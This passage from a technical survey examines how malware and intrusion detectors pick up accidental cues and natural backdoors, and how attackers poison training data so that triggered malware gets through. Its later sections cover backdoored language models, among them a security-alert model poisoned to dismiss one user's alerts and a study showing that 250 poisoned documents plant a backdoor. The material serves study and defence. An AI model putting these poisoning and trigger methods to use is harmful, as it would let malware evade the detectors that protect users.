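*Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), a survey, recommends adjusting the logits after training when each class's share of the training data is known. In theory, this minimises the average of the classes' error rates, so the miss rate on rare malware counts as much as the false positive rate on common harmless files. Margin adjustment instead trains the network to classify rare examples with a wider margin. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting where all classes are equally easy to recognise, logit adjustment does at least as well as margin adjustment on the worst-performing class.

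Combining two corrections can overcorrect. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested an image classifier with 100 classes, the largest with 100 times as many examples as the smallest. The classifier correctly labeled 18.2% of images from the rare classes with resampling alone and 26.1% with logit adjustment alone. With both, accuracy on the common classes was 48.7%, compared with more than 62% with either method alone. A team that has already balanced its training data shouldn't also apply the full logit adjustment for the original class proportions.

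### Where reweighting loses its effect

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each malicious example by a constant. If 1% of the examples are malicious, a factor of 99 gives the two classes equal total weight. This works in a model too simple to fit every training example, because the weights determine which errors add the least to the loss. A large network can often fit every example, and then there are no training errors left to trade off.

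Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with class weights between 256:1 and 1:256. Early in training, the weights changed the share of pictures that the networks labelled "dog", but after 1,000 passes through the data this effect had disappeared. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test picture, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting values. The 82% figure comes from majority votes among nine networks, which raises agreement, but even extreme weights evidently had little effect.

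Once a network separates its training examples, it can keep reducing the loss by making its outputs larger, without moving the boundary between the classes. Theorists have proved for linear models that the boundary then settles where it leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. Its position depends on where those examples lie, not on the weights they are given in the loss. Repeating the malicious examples doesn't move it, since the copies lie in the same places. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a theory of the effect for deep networks.

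Discarding benign examples changes the decision boundary because it removes training points. When Byrd and Lipton trained networks on unequal numbers of cats and dogs, the networks assigned more test pictures to the majority class, and reweighting didn't correct this. They suggest removing examples from the larger class instead if the training set is big enough.

Reweighting can still help a model that stops training early. Engineers usually fine-tune BERT, an older language model, for three or four passes, and Byrd and Lipton found that models with extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, also preserves part of the effect. But the strength of the penalty then controls how much the weights matter, and it has no natural connection to the class proportions. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes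 some later research that has tried to restore the effect in other ways. Anyone who reweights a large network should measure recall at the end of training to check whether the intended balance has survived.

### An experiment with 259,230 Android apps

Kan and colleagues measured the effect of class proportions in a realistic setting. They collected 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they excluded apps flagged by one to three. They trained two detectors on the apps from 2014 and tested them on the apps from 2015 to 2018. DREBIN is a linear classifier, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features.

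To raise the share of malware in the training data, they discarded harmless apps, keeping by preference those that the classifier found hardest to place. The test data kept its 10% malware throughout. For DeepDrebin, the results over the four test years were as follows, with recall and precision averaged over the 48 months:

| Malware in training | Malware missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
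|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16,961 | 2,069 | 22% | 69% |
| About 10% | 13,180 | 4,711 | 40% | 65% |
| 20% | 11,509 | 6,381 | 48% | 62% |
| 95% | 1,844 | 86,487 | 91% | 18% |

Raising the proportion of malware in the training data increased recall and lowered precision, as Bayes' rule predicts. Going from 10% to 20% malware caught 1,671 more malicious apps and added 1,670 false alarms, or about one false alarm per extra catch. Going from 20% to 95% added more than eight false alarms per extra catch. For DREBIN, going from 10% to 55% also increased recall, from 39% to 54%, and lowered precision, from 75% to 49%.

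Kan and colleagues prefer retraining with a different ratio of malware to benign samples over moving the threshold, because retraining can change the shape of the decision boundary to fit the malware better, while moving the threshold only shifts it. They try a series of ratios, test each on the last four months of the training period, and keep the best one that stays below a maximum error rate. Retraining takes more compute, so it makes sense to compare both methods on the same validation data first.

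Choosing the best ratio helped only slightly. Kan and colleagues report the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low when either is low. Averaged over the 48 months, the best ratio raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.53 for DeepDrebin and from 0.50 to 0.51 for DREBIN. The time order of the training and test apps mattered far more. Under cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the whole collection at random into training and test apps, F1 was 0.85 for DREBIN and 0.84 for DeepDrebin. When all test apps were newer than the training apps, it was 0.47 for DREBIN and 0.36 for DeepDrebin.

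Random splitting inflates results because it usually puts some members of every malware family into the training data, whereas in real use new families appear that were not in that data. Most of the decline was in detecting malware. Recall fell over the first two years while precision held up, and results for harmless apps stayed fairly stable for most of the four years. An ageing detector can therefore become more biased toward "benign" even if its threshold and the base rate stay the same. Changing the prior can raise recall somewhat, but the detector can learn what the new families look like only from newer malware examples.

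### What later work found

In *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors*, Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2022) re-tested ten detectors and concluded that the published results were too optimistic. They blame class imbalance, ageing, near-duplicate apps, disputed labels and a failure to test the detectors on malware that hides its code.

A detector's score can also differ between datasets that follow the rules of the TESSERACT study. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two such collections of Android apps, one of which matches the collection of Kan and colleagues in size, years and labelling rule. When trained on one year and tested on the next, DREBIN had an average F1 of 0.72 on the matching collection and 0.88 on the other.

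The choice of years alone could change the result. On the first collection, DeepDrebin reached 0.55 when trained on 2016 and tested on 2017, but 0.82 one year later. The labelling rule matters too. In the archive many researchers take their apps from, requiring four antivirus detections excludes more than 56% of the apps that at least one program flagged. The excluded apps are probably harder to recognise, so a test without them may understate how much malware a detector misses. Chow and colleagues recommend requiring at least two detections and reporting results from several pairs of years.

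### Cues that happen to accompany benign examples

The source of the apps had a larger effect than any of these choices. Chow and colleagues trained five detectors on data in which the harmless apps came from one group of app stores and the malware from another. When the test data was split between the stores in the same way, DREBIN's F1 was 0.90. When they swapped the stores, it fell to 0.08, and the other four detectors did no better. The detectors had largely learned to recognise the stores, as in the Google Play experiment described earlier. A detector trained on such data would miss most malware in the stores that supplied the harmless apps.

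Collection dates can create a similar cue. Kan and colleagues explain that if the malware in a data set is older than the harmless apps, functions that Android added after the malware was written occur only in the harmless apps. A classifier can then learn to treat newer functions as a sign that an app is benign, even though new malware also uses them.

These cues affect the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. A cue that is rarer among the malicious training examples than among the benign ones lowers the odds of "malicious", even if it has nothing to do with harm. Adding more examples from the same sources only reinforces the association.

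One detector can contain many such cues, as a study of internet domain names shows. Some malware contacts its operator through domain names that an algorithm generates. The infected computer tries many of them, but the operator has to register only one, so detectors look for generated names among a computer network's failed look-ups. *False Sense of Security* (Drichel and Meyer, 2023) examined a neural network that did this with 99.9% accuracy. In its training data, 7.64% of the benign names were invalid, for example because their ending didn't exist. Every malicious name was valid, because attackers have no use for an address that can't work. The network could therefore learn to classify invalid names as benign.

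Drichel and Meyer don't consider this a true bias, because an invalid name can't lead to a malicious server. But including invalid names makes the test results look better than they should, since these names are easy to classify. It also makes the network less likely to learn the difference between valid benign names and malicious ones. When Drichel and Meyer kept only valid names and used one name from each registered domain, the false positive rate rose from 0.26% to 4.2%.

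Other cues were more dangerous because attackers can imitate them. The prefix "www." occurred in 3,382 benign names and 183 malicious ones, out of about 1.2 million. The two classes were the same size, so the prefix was about 18 times as common among benign names. If the detector treated it as independent evidence, the odds of "malicious" would fall by a factor of 18, which would turn a score of 0.90 into 0.33. Only about 0.3% of the training names had the prefix, but when Drichel and Meyer added it to 585,907 malicious names that the detector had caught, 74% of them passed as benign.

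The end of the name had a similar effect. Drichel and Meyer retrained the detector without any names from Mirai, a family of malware, and then tested it on them. It caught every Mirai name ending in ".online" or ".tech" and missed every one ending in ".support", although the same algorithm had produced them all. Without Mirai, the training data contained no names ending in ".support", and the network tended to treat unfamiliar endings as benign. The ending ".tech" was also new, but the detector happened to catch those names because ".tech" resembled ".ch", which was common among the malicious names.

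### Removing accidental cues

Removing a cue can also remove useful information. To stop attackers from exploiting prefixes and endings, Drichel and Meyer trained a detector on only the part of each name that an operator has to register. On a data set of valid and varied names, it had a recall of 88.8% and a false positive rate of 10.5%, and it missed every name from two of the algorithms. The original detector had a recall of 99.98% and a false positive rate of 0.26%, which it achieved partly through shortcuts and partly through useful evidence.

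Drichel and Meyer then tested the reduced detector under more realistic conditions, training it on names from a university in 2017 and testing it on names from a company in 2019. It caught 85.7% of malicious names on average, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. The company's network had produced 311 million benign names, so this rate means about 1.6 million false alarms, more than the roughly 1.2 million malicious names in the test. They conclude that an operator should combine the results for several names from the same computer rather than act on a single name.

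The proposed system filters out invalid names, then runs the full and reduced detectors side by side. If only the reduced detector flags a name, someone may be exploiting a cue. If only the full detector flags it, the name may come from an algorithm that the reduced one can't recognise. This keeps the useful evidence without letting an added "www." decide the result, although someone still has to deal with the disagreements.

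Collecting benign and malicious samples from the same sources and period prevents many accidental cues. Chow and colleagues recommend doing this for app stores and testing each store separately. Where this isn't possible, engineers can add counterexamples, such as malicious names with the prefix, then retrain the model and repeat the matched-pair test.

### Natural backdoors

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* calls an accidental cue a natural backdoor if adding it to most inputs produces the same wrong label and a person would still classify the altered inputs correctly. The "www." prefix nearly meets this definition.

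The researchers downloaded 56 normally trained models: 40 for pictures, 14 for text and 2 for analysing program code. They found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model. Three existing scanners, built to find planted backdoors, detected 24, 53 and 65 of them, all simple patches. The researchers' own search also covered changes that spread across the whole picture, such as a colour filter, and triggers that vary from one picture to the next.

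One natural trigger, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, covered less than 1% of the picture but made a network assign 94% of 50,000 test pictures to the same wrong class. A planted patch used for comparison had about five times the area. In a model that classifies film reviews, inserting the word "tomatoes" could reverse the classification of 90% of the test reviews. In the models for program code, triggers of only five instructions worked more than 80% of the time.

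The total of 315 depends on what counts as a trigger, and the researchers accepted any change no larger than the corresponding planted trigger. One type of trigger replaces half of a picture with half of another, and they found it unsurprising that this nearly always changes the label. The small patches and single words are better evidence of a hidden weakness.

The main cause appears to be the training data. Researchers built triggers using three networks and tested them on five others that had different designs but the same training data. Most triggers worked more than 70% of the time, and the weakest worked about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. Design and training method had less influence. The researchers suspect that all the networks learn the same simple features, such as a texture or colour that occurs mostly in one class.

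A natural backdoor is as useful to an attacker as a planted one. To search for a trigger, the attacker needs a copy of the model and a few sample inputs, but not the training data. A similar model may be enough, because triggers often work on other models trained on the same data. Natural backdoors require a different defense, because there are no poisoned examples to delete and retraining from scratch on the same data will probably recreate the weakness.

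Several defences against planted backdoors failed against natural triggers, which consist of features that the network also uses on ordinary pictures. STRIP, for example, mixes each picture with others and rejects it if its label stays unusually stable, because a planted trigger tends to dominate the mixture. Natural triggers blend in instead. Against natural patches that worked on all classes, STRIP let through fewer than 20% of triggered pictures in only 3 of 20 models. Removing neurons that are inactive on clean pictures hardly helped either.

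Model hardening worked better. It generates triggers for the current model during retraining, adds them to training pictures and trains the model to give the correct label anyway. In one test with patch triggers, the success rate of natural patches fell from 95% to 27%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. Pictures made of two halves were still misclassified every time, and triggers that imitate a sunrise's colours still worked 73% of the time. Hardening with style triggers instead reduced the success rate of the sunrise triggers to 36%, but natural patches still worked 82% of the time. A defender therefore has to harden against each broad type of trigger and test each one separately.

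*Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) introduces NONE, a training method that is meant to prevent both planted and natural backdoors. Wang and colleagues observed that a fixed trigger makes some neurons active for nearly every input, so those neurons behave almost linearly. After each round of training, NONE looks for such neurons, removes the training examples that activate them unusually, and resets the neurons.

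In tests on four models with natural backdoors, NONE reduced the average attack success rate from 71% to 41%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 3.9 percentage points on average and by 9 at worst. Against planted backdoors, NONE reduced the average success rate from 93% to 2%. One likely reason for the gap is that natural triggers are spread through the ordinary training data, so removing a few suspicious examples leaves most of the pattern in place.

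## How poisoned training data makes a detector pass malicious inputs

The "www." prefix lowered a detector's malware scores by accident. An attacker can cause the same effect on purpose by inserting training examples that contain a chosen feature and are labeled "benign". The attacker can later add that feature to a malicious input to help it get past the detector.

### How a feature becomes evidence of harmlessness

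Suppose a training set contains 300,000 benign and 300,000 malicious files, and an unusual feature occurs in 30 of each, so it isn't evidence either way. If an attacker gets the feature into 6,000 more of the benign files, it becomes 201 times as common among benign files as among malicious files. A detector that treated the feature as independent evidence would divide a file's odds of being malicious by 201. Adding the feature to a malicious file with a score of 0.99 would then lower the score to 0.33.

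Poisoning works less well with a common feature. If the feature had already occurred in 3,000 files of each class, the same 6,000 poisoned files would have made it only three times as common among benign files, and the score would have fallen only to 0.97.

The poisoned examples can be malicious inputs falsely labeled "benign" or, in clean-label poisoning, benign inputs that are correctly labeled. Researchers generally consider clean-label attacks harder to carry out (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025, *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*).

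This difference arises because, with the usual loss for classifiers, training on an example shifts the network's score toward the label in proportion to the gap between them. A malicious file that scores 0.99 but is labeled benign (0) leaves a gap of 0.99. Apart from the trigger, the file looks like other malware, so the network must link the trigger to "benign" to close the gap without misclassifying other malware. A typical benign file might already score 0.01 because of its other features, so training on it hardly changes the network, even if it contains the trigger.

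Clean-label poisoning therefore works better with benign files that are hard for the detector to classify correctly. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered harmless programs until a malware detector gave them an average score of about 0.85. The average gap between these scores and the correct benign label of 0 is therefore about 0.85, nearly as large as the gap produced by falsely labelling a malicious file as benign.

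False labels without a trigger are easier to notice. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, 2026) studies a detector that keeps retraining on a stored sample of network traffic. Flipping labels in this sample makes the detector worse in general, so the damage is visible in ordinary performance figures.

### Why correct labels offer little protection

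An attacker who wants false labels in the training data needs some control over the labelling. For example, according to *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), the attacker could upload a poisoned dataset to a popular hosting site such as Zenodo or Kaggle, imitate the original dataset's site, or bribe a data-labelling firm. Rechecking the labels can reveal this kind of poisoning, but not the clean-label kind. *HalluProbe* (2026) points out that automatic filters that look for inconsistent labels are also less effective against clean-label poisoning.

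Security firms are exposed to clean-label poisoning because of how they collect and label training data. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that firms need tens to hundreds of millions of files, partly to cover the wide variety of harmless software. Many of these files come from services that accept uploads from anyone. The services scan each file with several antivirus programs, and firms use the results as labels.

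An attacker can poison the training data without controlling those antivirus programs. The attacker uploads harmless programs that contain the trigger, the antivirus programs correctly label them harmless, and the firm trains on them. Because malware keeps changing, firms have to retrain regularly, which gives the attacker repeated opportunities.

Two experiments suggest that such files would keep their labels. Severi and colleagues inserted triggers into harmless Windows programs and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. All of the successfully altered programs kept their benign label, and two commercial antivirus products didn't change any labels either. Xin and colleagues submitted 200 of their altered programs to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. Five or more engines flagged only 1% of them, and five is the threshold one widely used dataset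 uses for malware.

Checking labels still limits what an attacker can do. When the researchers used pieces of real malware to make harmless programs look suspicious, five or more antivirus engines flagged 97% of the resulting files. Those files would probably have entered the training data labeled as malware.

### Early attacks on malware and traffic classifiers

Severi and colleagues were among the first to plant backdoors in malware classifiers. They chose influential features for the trigger using an explanation method, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a score. Their training set, EMBER, described 600,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious, by 2,351 features each. They poisoned 6,000 benign entries, or 1% of the set.

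The first target was LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees. On average, it caught less than 3% of the malware that carried the most effective trigger, which set only eight features. The researchers counted only malware that a clean model had caught, which excludes files the detector would have missed without poisoning. Accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. Fooling a neural network took a larger trigger. The network still caught about 5% of the malware when the trigger altered 32 features, and under 1% when it altered 128.

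These figures assume that the attacker can set any feature to any value found in benign files. In real programs, most changes would break the file or affect other features, and the researchers' tool could reliably alter only 17 features. Under this limit, LightGBM still caught 56% to 83% of triggered malware at 1% poisoning, depending on the method used to choose the trigger. Only about two thirds of the successfully altered malicious programs still behaved maliciously. The attack was therefore feasible with real files, but much weaker than the unrestricted figures suggest.

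A malware author has little reason to help other authors' malware escape detection, so in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) designed a backdoor that needs both a trigger and the characteristics of one malware family. They tested it on a neural network, using a dataset of 149,534 Android apps. They poisoned 0.1% of the training data, or about 100 apps, all of which were benign and kept their correct labels.

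Across ten target families, the network passed between 74% and 98% of the targeted malware when it carried the trigger. It also passed between 9% and 66% of malware from other families with the same trigger, so the backdoor was much more selective for some target families than for others. A tester who found the trigger but tried it on malware from a different family might see only 9% pass. On apps without the trigger, F1 was between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for a clean network, so the network hadn't simply become more inclined to answer "benign".

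The attack required less knowledge than these tests assumed. When the researchers designed triggers for three of the families using only a tenth of the training data, between 49% and 95% of the target malware got past the detector.

Network traffic classifiers are harder to poison because they often receive summaries of traffic instead of individual messages. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila et al., 2023) studied classifiers that use statistics such as the number of connections and bytes within 30 seconds. The attacker could only add traffic, and that traffic had to follow the network protocols. Clean-label poisoning still worked when as little as 0.1% of the training data was poisoned.

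### Newer results on files and traffic

The poisoning rate alone is a poor guide to how well an attack will work. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the data in every test. They kept the trigger's features fixed for each dataset but set the values of those features in eight different ways. They chose which benign files to poison either at random or by their similarity to malware. The table gives the share of triggered malware that LightGBM passed, counting only malware that a clean model had caught.

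| Dataset | Random benign files | Benign files similar to malware |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER 2018 | 6–78% | 43–99% |
| EMBER 2024, 64-bit Windows programs | 3–17% | 67–99% |

Accuracy on clean files stayed between 97.6% and 98.9% whether an attack failed or let nearly all triggered malware through, so measuring it would not reveal a successful attack. The strongest triggers were often easy to find in the training data, but not always. On the 2024 data, one trigger worked on 99% of malware, yet a standard filter for unusual examples found only 10% of the poisoned files. The researchers changed the files' numerical descriptions without building the corresponding programs, so an attack with real files may be weaker.

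Xin and colleagues altered real programs to attack two neural networks, MalConv and MalConvGCG, which read a program's raw bytes. They fine-tuned both on 32,000 files, 320 of them poisoned, and averaged the results over five training runs. When the poisoned files were ordinary benign programs containing a trigger, 5% of malware containing the trigger passed MalConv and 10% passed MalConvGCG. When the benign programs were altered to resemble malware, 65% to 73% passed MalConv, depending on where the researchers placed the alterations, but only about 14% passed MalConvGCG.

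These rates include malware that the networks would have missed anyway, though that can't be more than about 3% given their accuracy on clean files. Results varied much more between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points for MalConv. In another experiment in the same paper, 95% of triggered malware passed MalConv at the same poisoning rate. A single successful attack can therefore misrepresent the average.

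The lowest poisoning rates come from work on network traffic. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) reports effective backdoors after poisoning 0.001% of the data, or one example in 100,000. In its detailed results for brute-force attacks, the success rate was 28% at this level, 79% at 0.002% and 100% at 0.005%. In tests with two-feature triggers, the detector's accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97%. All the experiments used one dataset and one network design, so these thresholds may not apply elsewhere.

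Timing features, such as the pauses between packets, were particularly effective triggers. Ariffin points out that an attacker can control these features in live traffic by sending packets faster or slower, without changing their contents.

Spelter and colleagues also found that clean detectors can be very sensitive to single features, so changing one feature may let many attacks through even without poisoning. A high success rate for a suspected trigger is therefore better evidence of poisoning if a clean model catches many more of the same inputs.

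### A language model that dismissed one user's alerts

In their alert study, Karlsen and Eilertsen imagined a security team that replaces its language model with a fine-tuned version because it scores higher on a benchmark. Someone has poisoned the new version to dismiss every alert from a user called Alice. The study included clean models for comparison, but the results don't show whether the poisoning created a backdoor.

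To test this, they invented 1,000 alerts about suspicious programs, 850 benign and 150 malicious. Each had a user name, a short description and a label. One description reported a process named after Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords. They also invented 200 malicious alerts from Alice and labelled them all benign. They added 100 to the original data and kept the other 100 for testing.

About 9% of the 1,100 alerts in the dataset were poisoned, a far larger share than in the malware studies. However, Karlsen and Eilertsen cite evidence that for language models the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

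They fine-tuned two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, to answer "benign" or "malicious". They used 90% of the data for training and the rest for validation.

| Model | Validation accuracy | Alice's malicious alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untuned | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama, clean fine-tuning | 96% | 20% |
| Llama, poisoned fine-tuning | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3, untuned | 17.3% | 0% |
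| Qwen3, clean fine-tuning | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3, poisoned fine-tuning | 82.7% | 100% |

Fine-tuning on clean data already made the models miss some of Alice's malicious alerts. Poisoning the data raised the miss rate by a further 80 percentage points for Llama, but by only 29 for Qwen3. Karlsen and Eilertsen nevertheless conclude that they created a perfectly reliable backdoor in a model that looked much better than the untuned one.

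### Backdoor or general collapse

The accuracy figures suggest another explanation, which is that the poisoned models may have answered "benign" to every alert. Each alert is labeled either "benign" or "malicious", so on the same alerts, the accuracy of always answering "benign" and the accuracy of always answering "malicious" must add up to 100%.

Untuned Qwen3 scored 17.3% and classified none of Alice's malicious alerts as benign. Poisoned Qwen3 scored 82.7% and classified all of them as benign. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the model had switched from giving one answer for every alert to giving the other.

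A tenth of the 1,100 alerts is 110. If 19 of these were labeled "malicious" and 91 "benign", a model that always answered "malicious" would score 17.3%, and one that always answered "benign" would score 82.7%. This split is an inference from the published percentages, and others are possible. Untuned Llama's 18.0% can't come from 110 alerts, since 19 correct answers would give 17.3% and 20 would give 18.2%. A validation set of 150 alerts, 26 malicious and 124 benign, would fit all six accuracies in the table. The argument about constant answers works with either set.

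Two other results fit a collapse better than a backdoor. Both poisoned models scored 82.7%, which would be a coincidence if each had learned its own way to tell alerts apart. Llama's accuracy was also 13 points lower than after clean fine-tuning. If it had learned to dismiss only Alice's alerts, its accuracy should have stayed near 96%, because it would have classified other alerts as accurately as before. Dismissing any of Alice's poisoned alerts in the validation set would also have counted as correct, since they had the same false label.

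Qwen3 may have been close to collapse even without poisoning. The original data was 85% benign, so a model that always answered "benign" should score about 85%. Clean fine-tuning brought Qwen3 to 86%.

The poisoned labels could also have caused a general bias toward "benign". In the poisoned dataset, 100 of the 250 malicious alerts were labeled "benign". If a model used only the description and not the user name, the best score it could learn for a typical malicious alert would be about 0.6. A small additional error would push that score below 0.5, and the model would then dismiss malicious alerts from everyone.

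Language models can also develop a bias toward benign inputs without poisoned training data. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) had models review alerts from a simulated computer network. Of the 39 attacks that earlier stages of the system had detected, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite dismissed every alert for 17, and the newer Gemini 4 did so for 12.

Canale also fine-tuned a Qwen3 model the same size as the one in the poisoning study. It wrongly dismissed 36% of alerts about types of attack that were missing from its training data. After further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, the figure rose to between 43% and 86% across six runs. This may be because dismissing an alert earned more reward on average than sending it for review whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%. A second round of ordinary fine-tuning instead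 of reinforcement learning reduced the figure to 13%. The high miss rates in the alert study could therefore have come partly from ordinary training choices.

Karlsen and Eilertsen report only overall accuracy and the result for Alice's alerts, so their study can't distinguish a backdoor from a general bias toward "benign". Doing so would require a separate result for malicious alerts from other users. If the poisoned models flagged those alerts but dismissed Alice's, her name would be a trigger. If they dismissed both, they would have a general bias. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting results for malware without the trigger and for other families with it.

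The control might not require any new training. The validation set presumably contains malicious alerts from other users, so the researchers could calculate recall on those alone. It would be more precise to give the models each malicious alert twice, once with Alice's name and once with another. Training another model with 100 mislabelled alerts from many different users would show whether the false labels cause a collapse even when no name is linked to them.

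## Why a backdoored model behaves well on clean inputs

A backdoored model does well on clean inputs, meaning inputs without the trigger, because a large network can learn both the normal task from clean training examples and an exception from poisoned ones. An attacker who can only add data therefore needs no separate step to hide the backdoor. Researchers disagree more about how much clean data protects a model. In some experiments, clean data made almost no difference, and in others it strengthened the backdoor.

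### Learning the clean task and the trigger together

Training on a poisoned data set minimises one sum with two parts. In the notation used earlier, where $x^{*}$ is an input with the trigger and $t$ is the target class, the sum is

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(x_i), z_i\right) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(x^{*}_j), t\right)$$

The loss is low on both the clean and the poisoned examples only if the network classifies clean inputs correctly and puts triggered inputs in the target class. A network that put every input in the target class would have a high loss on the clean examples, and one that ignored the trigger would have a high loss on the poisoned ones.

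A few poisoned examples can account for most of this sum. Suppose there are 9,900 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones with false labels, and a network that ignores the trigger gives the true class of every example a probability of 99%. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label, so each clean example adds about 0.01. Each poisoned example adds at least 4.6, because at most 1% of the probability is left for the target class. The poisoned 1% of the data causes more than 80% of the total loss, and the network can remove most of that loss by learning one simple rule about the trigger. Clean-label poisoning has a weaker effect, for the reason given earlier.

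Networks usually learn to associate the trigger with the attacker's label early in training. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked the loss on clean and poisoned examples under nine attacks. In all nine, the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones during the first few passes through the data, and in six it was almost zero after two passes. The trigger is easier to learn because it is often the same simple pattern in every poisoned example, while clean data includes difficult examples that take many passes to learn.

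*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found that in most cases the loss on poisoned examples fell faster than the loss on clean ones. Early in training, the poisoned examples also had larger gradients, so each of them changed the network's parameters more than a clean example did. With the BadNets attack, the loss on poisoned examples sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, but the network still learned the backdoor by the end of training.

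### Units that stay silent on clean inputs

A backdoor can depend on units (neurons) that output zero on clean inputs. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Suppose the total is −2 for a clean picture and the trigger adds 5. The unit then outputs 0 without the trigger and 3 with it. If it connects to the target class with a weight of 4, the trigger raises that class's logit by 12. If the unit outputs 0 on every clean picture, removing it wouldn't change the results of a test on clean pictures.

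Gu and colleagues found units in their road-sign network that were active on inputs with the trigger and almost inactive on clean ones. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*Fine-Pruning*, 2018) found them in networks for recognising faces and spoken digits too. For the face network, they added a particular pair of sunglasses to pictures of 180 people and labelled them all as one target person. The network recognised 97.8% of clean faces correctly and identified everyone wearing the sunglasses as the target. In its last convolutional layer, some units were active on the faces with sunglasses and almost inactive on clean faces. These units probably carried the backdoor, because the backdoor stopped working when the researchers removed the units that were least active on clean inputs.

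Further training on clean data also doesn't change a unit's weights while the unit outputs zero. A small change to those weights has no effect on the network's output, so their gradient is zero. Fine-tuning can still weaken the backdoor indirectly by changing other parts of the network.

However, a backdoor doesn't need separate units. Liu and colleagues also built an attack that concentrates the clean task and the backdoor in the same units. In language models, the two may share parts of the network even when the attacker doesn't design for it. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of backdoors that switch a model's output to another language, where the trigger acted largely through parts of the network that already represented the output language. Because the trigger in such a model activates an existing ability, a search for units used only by the backdoor could find nothing.

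### Which triggers work best

A trigger works best when it makes an input unlike any clean one. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, show this for a trigger that shifts every poisoned input by the same amount. In their setting there are two classes, 0 and 1, and the attacker labels all poisoned inputs 0. Let $\rho$ be the poisoned share of the data and $f(x)$ the probability that a clean input $x$ belongs to class 1. Let $p(x)$ and $p^{*}(x)$ measure how common inputs like $x$ are among clean and triggered examples. In the poisoned data, the probability of label 1 is then

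$$f_{\text{poisoned}}(x) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,p(x)\,f(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p(x) + \rho\,p^{*}(x)}$$

Where triggered inputs are very rare compared with clean ones, this value is almost the same as $f(x)$, so a model that learns the poisoned data perfectly still classifies clean inputs correctly. Where triggered inputs are far more common, the value is close to zero. With 1% poisoning, such a model assigns an input that certainly belongs to class 1 to class 0 once inputs like it are more than 99 times as common among triggered examples as among clean ones.

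For a trigger of a given size, the attacker's best choice is therefore to shift inputs in the direction in which clean data thins out fastest. If the data follows a bell curve, this is the direction in which clean inputs vary least. In pictures of handwritten digits, for example, the corners are nearly always black. Brightening a corner slightly makes the picture unlike the clean ones, while the same change in the middle resembles ordinary variation in handwriting. If clean inputs don't vary at all in some direction, even a tiny shift in that direction is in theory enough for the backdoor to work, given sufficient data. This helps explain why attackers can use triggers that people can't see.

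Tests on images support the theory's claim about the trigger's magnitude. Wang and colleagues placed a small square in the corner of digit images and CIFAR-10 photographs, and poisoned 5% of each data set. On the photographs, the backdoor worked 51% of the time when the square's brightness was 1 out of 255, and 99% of the time when it was 30. Accuracy on clean photographs also rose, from 82% to 93%. A trigger that is too faint therefore weakens the backdoor and lowers clean accuracy, because the network cannot reliably separate triggered images from clean ones.

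The theory also describes a trade-off in which poisoning too large a share of the training data reduces accuracy on clean inputs, while poisoning too little leaves the backdoor weak. Its main results assume that the poisoned share stays fixed as the data set grows. Wang and colleagues left open whether an attack can succeed when the share shrinks towards zero, but suspected that the answer depends on the data and the learning method.

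### How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

Poisoning a tiny share of the training data can plant a backdoor in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random word fragments, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

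With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, it didn't work. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

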